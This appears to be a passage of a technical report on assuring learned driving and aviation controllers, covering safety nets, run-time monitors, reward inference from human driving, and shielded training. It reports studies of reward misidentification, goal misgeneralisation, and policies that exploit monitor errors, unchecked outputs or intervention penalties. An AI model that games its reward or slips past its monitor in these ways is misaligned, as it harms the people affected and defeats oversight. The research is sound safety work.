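One reason to use a network, even though ordinary software can find the centreline, is that steering needs a more precise estimate than monitoring does. An estimate that is a metre out may be good enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway but too rough for smooth steering. Both the network and the monitors estimate a distance that anyone could check with a tape measure, whereas a planner deciding how long to wait behind a cyclist has no such quantity to estimate.

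### Safety nets for a collision-avoidance network

A safety net is a stored list of a network's known mistakes and the correct answers. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft.

The designers of ACAS X calculated the best advice for each combination of variables such as range, relative heading and rate of climb, and stored the results in a table. Even a heavily reduced table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce such tables, then checked every entry and stored a correction wherever a network was wrong. At run time, the software first checks for a stored correction and runs the network only if there is none.

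| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | about 2.2 million | about 36 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's answer in every situation on the list. For those situations, this is stronger than the statistical bounds on generalisation that EASA asks for, because every case has been tested. Contrary to normal practice, the team used the same data for training and testing and wanted the networks to memorise it.

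Christensen and colleagues found no network too poor for the method, because a worse network only needs a longer list of corrections. But the method guarantees correct answers only at the table's grid points, and the software rounds real situations to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has steps of 9 degrees in bearing, so the true bearing can be up to 4.5 degrees from the one checked. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A comparable grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with 53,792 in the study.

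A safety net needs a table that gives the correct output for every input in advance. The main obstacle for an inferred objective is that developers who train a planner on human driving do not have such a table. Even the ACAS X table came from an optimisation, and if the scores in that optimisation had undervalued some danger, the safety net would reproduce the resulting bad advice.

### Cars with a separate safety layer

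At least two companies describe a learned driving system with a separate safety layer. In January 2026, NVIDIA described its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two stacks, with a learned end-to-end model doing the main driving and a conventional safety stack running in parallel. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that an onboard layer validates the trajectories its learned model generates. Neither account gave the switching conditions, the limits of the fallback or how often the safety layer intervenes, so outsiders can't judge from them how well the layers work.

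A safety layer is harder to design for a car than for a jet with Auto GCAS. The ground does not move, and the air above a diving jet is usually empty, so pulling up is nearly always a good fallback. Hard braking in traffic is less dependable because it can cause a collision. If a false alarm makes a car brake at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, and a driver 30 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first, because avoiding a collision would have required a gap of 45 metres.

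False alarms must therefore be extremely rare. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, but the car misses more real obstacles. Suppose each sensor reports an imaginary obstacle in 1 check in 1,000 and misses a real one in 1 check in 100, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, false alarms fall to 1 in a million, but the car misses about 1 real obstacle in 50. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, it misses only 1 in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about 1 in 500. Heavy rain can affect both sensors at once, which makes their agreement less informative.

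The safety layer also needs its own way of finding obstacles. If it relies on the planner's perception system and that system misses a cyclist, the planner may steer toward the cyclist and the safety layer will not intervene.

### Mistakes in the monitor itself

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez et al., 2025) points out that a monitor itself needs both verification and validation.

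NASA uses a tool called Copilot to generate monitor programs for experimental vehicles. A checker built for Copilot tries to prove that each generated program behaves exactly as its specification requires. When run on Copilot's own test examples, the checker exposed several bugs in the tool, including unsafe use of memory and a function that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. Copilot's developers have since fixed them. Such bugs are a warning, because run-time assurance depends on the monitor being the part that engineers can trust.

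This kind of checker verifies the code but cannot validate the specification. Suppose an engineer specifies a handover distance of 46.1 metres for the braking car, but the distance sensor sits two metres behind the front bumper. Even if the code implements the specification perfectly, in the worst case the car hits the obstacle at about 18 km/h. Someone has to notice that the specification should have given the distance from the bumper.

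### Has a civil certificate relied on run-time assurance?

As of December 2026, no civil aviation certificate appears to have relied on run-time assurance of a learned component, at any assurance level. Auto GCAS is a military system. The case for Collins's cruise-level function, at level D, depends on evidence about the network and on the pilot's judgement rather than on run-time assurance. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations of conventional assurance for learned components up to level C, including a classifier for runway signs, but these were research rather than certifications.

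*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* called run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. That may still be right. The easiest components to certify this way would be those like the taxiing network, whose safety limit engineers can already state in metres.

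## Can human behaviour serve as the specification?

Human behaviour can supply much, but not all, of a specification. Recordings show what people did in the situations they met, but not why, so they do not establish what a component should do in a situation nobody recorded. Although developers can narrow this gap by choosing their data well, at some point a person has to add a judgement that the recordings do not contain.

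### The case for learning from drivers

Most passengers can tell good driving from bad within a few minutes, but few could write down the rule they are applying. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task whose reward function is hard to write, because it would have to state exactly how to trade off several aims. A driver stuck behind a cyclist weighs the delay, the cyclist's comfort and the oncoming traffic. No highway code specifies how much weight each should get, but every overtaking manoeuvre implies a weighting. A large set of driving recordings contains many such trade-offs, made by people who stood to bear some of the consequences.

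Governments already accept behaviour as evidence. A driving examiner watches a learner for perhaps an hour, then licenses them to drive for decades, without asking for a written account of their aims. It is fair to ask why a planner that engineers have watched for millions of kilometres should need more.

Inferring a reward function also has a potential advantage over copying actions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a correctly identified reward function carries over to new surroundings. A planner trained on how bad a collision is can calculate when to brake on an unfamiliar road, whereas one that has learned only where people brake cannot.

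Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward function used only as a tool for imitation need not match what the demonstrators really wanted, but that the match is crucial if the purpose is to find out what people want. Imitation is enough for an assessor who cares only about conditions like those in the recordings, but not for one who has to predict what the planner will do elsewhere.

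### One set of recordings, several planners

Take a very simple model of the planner at the stop line, in which the probability of stopping is

P(stop) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1).

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The input x₁ is 1 if there is a stop line and 0 if not, and x₂ does the same for cross traffic. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each input matters and are learned in training.

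Suppose the developers recorded only at busy times, so that every junction in the data has both a stop line and cross traffic. Both inputs are then always 1, and the formula becomes σ(w₁ + w₂ − 1). If drivers stopped 98 per cent of the time, the weights must add up to about 5, because σ(4) is 0.98. Any two weights with that sum fit the data equally well.

| w₁ (stop line) | w₂ (cross traffic) | Stops at recorded junctions | Stops at a line with no traffic |
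|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 98% | 27% |

The planner in the top row obeys the stop line. The one in the bottom row responds only to traffic, and it rolls through an empty junction nearly three times in four. A million more recordings from busy junctions would let us estimate the sum more precisely, but they wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows.

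Training software will return an answer anyway. Many methods favour small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 2.5 and 2.5. If an engineer had coded cross traffic as 2 instead of 1, the data would fix w₁ + 2w₂ at 5, and the smallest pair would be w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The planner would then stop at an empty junction half the time instead of 82 per cent of the time. The choice of units here determines how often the car obeys a stop line, but a safety review would be unlikely to examine it.

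A little data of the right kind would help considerably. A driver is 3.7 times as likely to stop at an empty junction if w₁ is 5 as if it is 0, so five recordings of drivers stopping at empty junctions would favour the first planner over the last by about 650 to 1.

### Which certification objective fails?

Worryingly, all four planners pass verification if the requirement is to stop at junctions like the recorded ones and each planner takes whichever action has the higher probability. They stop at every test junction, but the planner in the bottom row never stops at an empty junction. Testing on held-back recordings does not expose this, because those junctions also have both a line and traffic. Ten thousand such tests would support the same bound on the failure rate for the planner that ignores the line as for the one that obeys it.

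Traceability half works. Developers can trace w₁ back to the recordings but not to a requirement, because none covers a stop line without traffic.

The data-completeness objective can catch the problem if the operational design domain (ODD) lists stop lines and cross traffic as separate parameters, because a table of their combinations would then have an empty cell. This check takes little effort, and developers should do it, but it gets harder as the list grows. Twenty yes-or-no parameters have more than a million combinations. The check also cannot find a gap in a parameter that nobody listed.

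The most serious failure is in validation, the check on whether the requirement itself is complete and correct. Suppose developers fill the gap in the data by recording empty junctions, and find that 70 per cent of drivers stop there. That gives a w₁ of about 1.85 and settles both weights. The data are now complete and the model is accurate, but the planner will roll over the line at 30 per cent of empty junctions, and nobody has yet decided whether a car should do that.

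### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

The ambiguity does not come from the simplicity of the example. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

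(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that a driver would never gain by trying a different action for one step and then returning to the observed policy.

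If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A driver who gains nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one way of driving, so every way is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. That excludes the zero reward function, but like the preference for small weights, it is a convention rather than something inferred from the data.

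Amin and Singh separate harmless ambiguity in the reward function from ambiguity that causes problems. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what anyone does. Problems arise when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Suppose one function deducts ten points for hitting an obstacle, and another deducts ten points for failing to brake in front of one. On a dry road where braking always works, both produce the same driving. On ice, where steering round the obstacle may be the only way to miss it, the second still penalises failing to brake.

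Real drivers are not perfectly consistent, and this helps a little. Researchers often assume that people choose better actions more often, with a known amount of noise. A constant reward would then make a driver choose every action equally often, so it no longer explains all behaviour, as *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out for one such model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, with n states and k actions, n numbers in the reward function remain free, one for each state. The reward function has nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add to 1.

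The hundred drivers at the stop line illustrate what those free numbers mean. Seventy stopped and thirty rolled, so under the noise model the value of stopping exceeded that of rolling by λ × ln(70/30), or 0.85λ, where λ is the size of the noise. But this total combines how much drivers mind crossing the line now with what they expect to happen afterwards. A driver who dislikes breaking the law and one who fears a hidden car could both value stopping by the same 0.85λ more than rolling, yet they would behave differently at a junction with a perfect view.

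Behaviour also gives no information about situations that the demonstrators never reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for the same kind of noise model, that the rewards in those situations can change without affecting the observed behaviour. Careful drivers rarely skid, so recordings of their driving contain little information about what matters during a skid.

### What several environments can settle

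Watching the same people in different environments removes much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can freely choose the environments needs only a few to recover the reward function, apart from its scale and a constant. In Cao and colleagues' noise model, two sufficiently different environments are enough, as is one environment with two demonstrators who have different discount factors.

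Rolland and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They stack the transition probabilities of two environments into a single matrix and compute its rank, which counts its independent columns. With |S| states, the reward function is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. An assessor could repeat that check, which is not true of most arguments about learned objectives. But the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, and for traffic these probabilities are always estimates.

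Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward function if some part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. This gap is often harmless, since a planner penalised for rain can't avoid the penalty by acting differently. They also give conditions under which an incompletely identified reward function is still enough to train an optimal policy in a new environment.

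The result about two discount factors is more fragile, because it assumes that the observer knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) dropped this assumption in a toy problem with two demonstrators. For every pair of discount factors tried, there was a reward function that reproduced the behaviour, but about 40 per cent of those functions did badly on new tasks.

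In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved the general form of the junction example. Even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the reward function ambiguous if another environment can reveal differences that the first cannot. They generated 50 small grid worlds with different layouts and the same underlying reward, and kept a fifth for testing. Their algorithm picks environments that each rule out different reward functions, then picks the feedback to collect in them. It used about 4 to 12 environments on average, and the resulting policies lost nothing on the unseen layouts in one type of world and almost nothing in the other. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random did worse.

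This is encouraging, but the simulated teacher in those experiments had access to the true reward function. Nobody knows that function for a driving planner, which is why it has to be inferred. The work also relies on a given list of the features that matter, and for driving that list is a large part of what is unknown.

### Preferences and mistakes look the same

All of these results assume some fixed link between what people want and what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward function R and a decision process p, sound or faulty, that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R), and for any behaviour and any R, some p would produce that behaviour from that R.

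A driver who rolls over a stop line could want to do so and be good at getting what they want. The driver could equally want nothing and be acting from fixed habit, or want the opposite of everything they are seen to do and choose the worst option every time. These explanations predict the same actions in every environment, so watching the driver in more environments does not help distinguish them.

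Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. The three odd explanations are hardly longer than a bare description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases is much longer. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of almost the same length, with the wishes and the decision process both reversed. They admit that the argument assumes a reasonable language for measuring length, because one could invent a language in which the right answer is shortest. Inventing that language, however, would require knowing the answer.

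They conclude that an observer must bring "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no observation can supply. People make these assumptions about each other constantly and mostly agree on them. The driving test works because the examiner already assumes that the learner does not want to crash, notices roughly what other people notice and will treat tomorrow's junction much like today's. An examiner cannot safely assume any of this about a trained network.

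Researchers have only partly established how accurate the assumptions must be. Skalse and Abate think no model of human decisions will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so the important question is whether a small error in the model produces a large error in the reward function. They cite experiments in which wrong models did cause large errors, which shrank as the models improved. Better psychological models are therefore worth having, though they would still rest on an assumption about how people make decisions.

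### Drivers who break rules or disagree

The thirty drivers who rolled over the line may have valued their time above the rule, or meant to stop and misjudged it, or seen an empty road and thought the rule pointless there. A method that assumes random noise around a sensible aim can handle occasional lapses, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind distort the inference. If most recorded drivers do 55 km/h where the limit is 50, the inferred aim will be near 55.

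Deleting the clips in which drivers illegally rolled through the stop also removes the other choices they made at that junction, such as how far to creep forward and which gap to take. If impatient drivers are also the ones who merge decisively, a model trained on the remaining clips will learn to hesitate.

Disagreement between people is easily mistaken for noise. A 70 per cent stopping rate could mean a hundred drivers who each stop seven times in ten, or seventy who always stop and thirty who never do. If each driver is recorded at only one junction, the two cases produce identical data. With ten junctions per driver, they are easy to tell apart, because about 3 per cent of drivers would stop every time in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. The difference matters because the drivers in the second case have two different aims, and a reward function fitted to the mixture describes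 neither group.

Ratings do not escape this. Suppose three people judge three manoeuvres at the junction: waiting, creeping forward and going.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Wait | Creep | Go |
| Practical | Creep | Go | Wait |
| Dislikes half measures | Go | Wait | Creep |

Two of the three raters prefer waiting to creeping, two prefer creeping to going, and two prefer going to waiting. Standard preference learning gives each manoeuvre one score, and only equal scores treat these votes fairly. The fitted function would therefore rank no manoeuvre above another, although every rater has a clear ranking. Hiring more raters with the same mix of views would not change this. Someone has to decide whose ranking counts, which the road regulators have partly done by naming a competent and careful driver as the standard.

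### Experiments on objectives that came out wrong

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a policy learned by imitation can mistake an effect for a cause. For example, the training images may include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from the light, but if it relies on the light on the road, it will brake only when it is already braking.

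Older experiments in a realistic driving simulator compared a planner that received a record of the car's own recent path with one that did not. The planner with the record predicted held-out human driving better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the counts varied widely, and needed more than twice as many interventions. A likely reason is that people mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a planner can predict them well by copying the last action but drives badly when it does so.

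Leaving information out can also make imitation fail. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives the example of an imitator with no access to the speed limit, which cannot learn to drive like someone who is following it. The data therefore have to include everything the driver used, and training has to ignore the rest. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge and reviews remedies for driving, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training, while *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people were looking.

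Preference learning can fail in the same way. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward functions for three simulated robots to more than 52,000 comparisons each. Test accuracy here is the share of unseen comparisons that the fitted function got right.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success when trained on the fitted reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
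|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The fitted function rewarded moving the spoon in that direction and kept rewarding it past the mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one that delivered food. Training a policy is a search for high scores, so it leads to cases that the function scores too highly. A test set of ordinary examples contains few such cases. The comparisons came from a known reward function, so disagreement among people did not contribute to the error.

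A policy can learn the wrong aim even from a correct reward function, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the best-known early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a game character to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the character usually ran skilfully past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a repeat of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the character to find them anywhere.

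Varied training alone does not reliably prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on randomly varied grid worlds still learned wrong goals. Methods that concentrate training where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more robust, though not perfect.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether it is possible to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in a maze, then had each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairings. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of unseen pairs, although training did not require the agents to be this consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour,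 but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes the agent followed colour 89 per cent of the time. Which feature an agent follows therefore seems to depend on details that few developers would examine.

Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a second stage that rewarded something else. Habits copied from drivers might likewise survive when developers train a planner on recordings and then refine it with a reward function. The experiments used small agents in mazes, so they give developers a reason to test for the effect in cars but don't show that it occurs there. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted the agents' preferences from their training history with good accuracy. Such a model would be very useful to assessors if it worked for larger systems.

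### Ways to make behaviour a better specification

Targeted data is the most direct remedy. Developers look for recordings in which features that usually occur together appear separately, such as stop lines without traffic. Someone has to know which features to separate, which is easy for a stop line but was not for the spoon. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets out conditions under which varied environments make it possible to distinguish relevant factors from those that merely accompany them. One condition is that the relevant factors have the same relationship to the reward in every environment. Driving across countries may break this condition, since a gap that is polite in one city can be rude in another.

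Developers can also ask people about cases where the candidates disagree. The four planners in the table agree at busy junctions, so developers should ask what to do at an empty one. De Haan and colleagues chose their questions this way and needed far fewer than a standard method of querying an expert. The type of question also matters. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed the possibilities fastest with a budget of five queries, whereas comparisons narrowed them furthest with no limit. The approach works only if people can answer reliably about situations they may never have faced. It also requires the candidates to include a good one, because if they all ignore cyclists, they will not disagree in ways that prompt developers to ask about cyclists.

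An engineer can fill the gap directly by writing a prior. Requiring w₁ to be at least 4 makes the planner stop at an empty junction at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the recordings contain. More general priors are less dependable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses assumptions such as sparsity, which means that only a few things affect the reward. At the junction, the two sparsest answers are a planner that responds only to the line and one that responds only to traffic, so sparsity does not settle the choice between them, which is the one that matters. A prior has to be true as well as specific, and a specific prior is in effect a requirement, which is an advantage because an assessor can validate it.

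The last option is to keep every reward function that fits and choose actions that are acceptable under all of them. A planner that might be meant to stop either 27 or 98 per cent of the time would stop, because stopping at an empty junction takes only a few seconds. This approach works only if the right reward function is among those kept and some action is acceptable under all of them. With a lorry close behind, there may be no such action. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies a stricter limit. If developers assume nothing about how people make mistakes, every reward function stays in the set alongside its exact opposite, and no action is acceptable under both. Even the most cautious planner therefore needs someone to write down which aims to rule out.

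## What can a monitor guarantee when the goals are learned?

A monitor can guarantee that a system stays within limits that engineers have specified, whatever goal the learned component pursues, but not that the component pursues the right goal within them. For a planner trained on human driving, a monitor can rule out some collisions, but it can prevent lawbreaking, rudeness or poor judgement only if engineers define limits for those too.

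### One guarantee for every objective

Because the simplex proof does not depend on what is inside the complex controller, it covers every policy the controller could contain. If R is the recoverable set, A is the constraint set and x(t) is the vehicle's state at time t, then

for every policy π: if x(0) is in R, then x(t) is in A for every t ≥ 0.

An objective affects the vehicle only through the policy it produces, so the statement also holds for every objective. Four planners fitted the busy-junction recordings equally well. An assessor who can't tell which one is in the car can still be sure, under the proof's assumptions, that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle.

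In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a valid safety filter keeps a system in its safe set throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces. They tested this on a simulated toy car that had to reach a goal among pillars, or circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated the fallback before accepting each command, and the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two training methods without a filter.

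A monitor's guarantee holds only if the planner affects the world solely through commands that the monitor checks. Suppose the monitor checks only steering and braking. A planner that controls the indicators could signal a left turn but drive straight on, causing another driver to pull out. The monitor would respond only after the other car had moved, possibly too late. Engineers would have to monitor the indicators as well, or design the fallback to cope with such reactions.

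### Limits that are hard to measure

Oh and colleagues define failure with a margin function, g(s), which is negative in every state the system must never enter. For the braking car, g could be the distance to the obstacle. Engineers need a function like this for each property they want to guarantee, and the vehicle must be able to compute it from its sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early work on monitors for learning agents, has the same requirement. Its monitor does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, but it needs a written specification and an approximate model of when actions are unsafe.

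Much of what people want from a driver is hard to put in this form. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give tailgating as an example. A car can measure the gap in front of it, but whether the gap is too small depends on the speed, the road and the traffic. A rule against frightening cyclists is even harder to write, because no sensor on the car measures fear.

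Some aims require a car to do something eventually, rather than to stay within a limit. However long a car waits, it has not yet broken the rule "get across the junction eventually", and a car that never moves can comply with every limit on collisions. Other aims concern many journeys at once. A car could cause unreasonable disruption by waiting slightly too long at thousands of junctions, even if no single wait was unreasonable.

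Researchers have tried to widen the range of limits a monitor can enforce by learning the margin function. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains it on an annotator's labels of what a robot observed, because earlier methods needed hand-designed tests of measurable quantities. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets the constraint change while the robot is running. But the raw representation inside its learned model was poorly suited to detecting failures, so the design needed another learned component to correct for this. These filters are useful where the alternative is no monitor, but they require an assessor to trust a trained network in the monitor, which is the problem run-time assurance was supposed to avoid.

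### An empty stop line

Suppose the junction's stop line is 3 metres before the nearest lane of the crossing road, and the planner rolls over it at 10 km/h. At that speed, with the same braking and delays as in the earlier example, the monitor has to hand over 2.5 metres before an obstacle. So even a monitor that assumes a vehicle is hidden behind the parked van would not intervene at the line. It would brake half a metre later if the view was still blocked. If the van has gone and the road is visibly empty, it would not brake at all, and the car could break the law at every such junction without triggering the monitor.

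A stop rule fixes this. The monitor records whether the car has stopped within two metres of the line and treats the line as an obstacle until it has. The formula for the handover distance stays the same, so the monitor intervenes 2.5 metres before the line at 10 km/h and 25 metres before it at 50 km/h. The car now stops under all four planners, whatever weights they learned.

The rule has to look ahead, because if it only forbade crossing the line, the car could reach the line at 50 km/h, unable to avoid crossing it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this weakness in an earlier design, in which a supervisor gives a learning agent a list of legal actions to choose from. The agent can choose a legal action that later makes a violation unavoidable.

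Adding the stop rule also means writing down part of the objective that the developers had left to the recordings, namely that obeying a stop line matters more than saving four seconds. They also have to settle details that the recordings left open, such as whether 1 km/h counts as stopped and whether a police officer's signal overrides the line. This is an improvement because an assessor can validate the rule and test the car against it. But the planner still decides how far to creep forward and which gap to take. Engineers could add rules for those choices too, but a monitor with a rule for everything would be the complete specification of driving that nobody could write.

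### Planners that keep reaching the limit

The planner that responds only to traffic would roll through 73 of every 100 empty junctions. To enforce the stop rule, the monitor would brake hard at all 73. The car would be legal but unpleasant to ride in, and drivers behind it would have to react to frequent sudden stops.

A monitor typically has to intervene often when a component's goal conflicts with a limit. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies trained without the safety filter kept proposing unsafe commands, so the system oscillated between the policy and the override. In one variant of a pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), run-time assurance overrode the learned policy on 80.6 per cent of steps, so the system was in effect a conventional controller. Such a system may be safe, but there is little point in certifying its learned part.

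Frequent interventions also give a real monitor more chances to fail, and the failures may not be random. If the highest scores lie beyond the limit, training will favour any state in which the monitor mistakenly lets the policy cross it. A monitor that is wrong in one state in a million could be wrong far more often in the states that a trained policy tends to reach. A failure rate measured with human pilots or random commands is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor will fail with a planner that has the wrong goal.

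### When stopping is not safe

The simulation-based filter that Oh and colleagues tested was valid because the toy car was always safe once it had stopped. A car that stops halfway across a junction is not safe, so it usually has to keep going once it has entered the crossing road. The monitor therefore has to confirm, before the car enters, that there is time to get across.

If the road is 7 metres wide and the car is 4.5 metres long and accelerates from rest at 2 m/s², the car needs 3.4 seconds to clear the road. In that time, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 47 metres. If the best view past the van is 30 metres, a monitor that accounts for a possible hidden vehicle will never let the car cross.

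Engineers could instead assume that an approaching driver will brake. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 30 metres, so the monitor would now let the car go. But this also lets the car make a stranger brake hard, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. An assumption about other drivers can therefore include a judgement about delay and danger, even in a monitor that only prevents collisions.

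Sometimes every available action does harm. The simplex proof does not apply to a vehicle that is already outside its recoverable set, and the designers need some way to rank the harms to choose an action.

### Training with the monitor switched on

In shielded reinforcement learning, developers keep the monitor active while the policy trains. The policy receives the reward for the action that the monitor lets through, which may not be the one the policy proposed. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because the monitor is part of the environment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shielding as a counterpart to safety filters and simplex architectures.

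Filtering out unsafe actions need not reduce performance in the long run. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. They proved that the best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without one. A perfect filter leaves any safe policy unchanged, so training can still find it. The filtered behaviour is always safe, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. In the toy-car tasks, the filtered policies matched or beat the unfiltered ones.

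However, the theorem applies to whatever reward function the developers supply. If they fitted it to human ratings and it overvalues speed, filtered training leads towards the safe policy that scores highest on that faulty function. In Tien and colleagues' feeding experiment, a filter that kept the spoon from hitting the patient's face would still have let the robot move the spoon behind the patient's head, where the fitted function gave a high score.

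A good score does not show that a policy is safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield earned a reasonable reward in a small simulated world containing lava, but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

The main drawback of shielded training is that the policy can come to depend on the monitor. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), this happens because the action carried out no longer depends on the policy's proposal when a conventional filter steps in, so training gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found the same effect in an agent that never learned to avoid the states its shield kept it out of.

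Two experiments switched the monitor off after training to measure how much the trained policies depended on it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that steered a simulated robot past obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 agents, many of them to dock a spacecraft. The table shows the share of successful attempts.

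| Task | Extra signal during training | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | None | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation | Reward for safe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Docking in two dimensions | None | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | None | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Penalty for interventions | 89% | 92% |

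The 38.7 per cent is below the 51.4 per cent success rate of a navigation policy trained with no safety measures, so training with the monitor alone had made the policy worse at avoiding obstacles by itself. An extra reward largely solved the problem in navigation, but a penalty only partly solved it in two-dimensional docking. Hamilton and colleagues also found that whether an agent became dependent on the monitor could vary with the random numbers used in training, even when the settings were identical.

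A policy and the monitor it trained with are therefore best certified as one product. If a manufacturer later loosens the monitor, earlier tests are poor evidence of how the planner will drive. Developers also cannot tell from tests with the monitor on whether a planner has learned to stop at the line or relies on the monitor to stop it. They can find out by switching the monitor off in simulation.

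Penalizing a planner when the monitor intervenes also requires care, because the penalty discourages interventions rather than danger. If the monitor's sensors miss cyclists at dusk, the planner is not penalized for passing too close to them.

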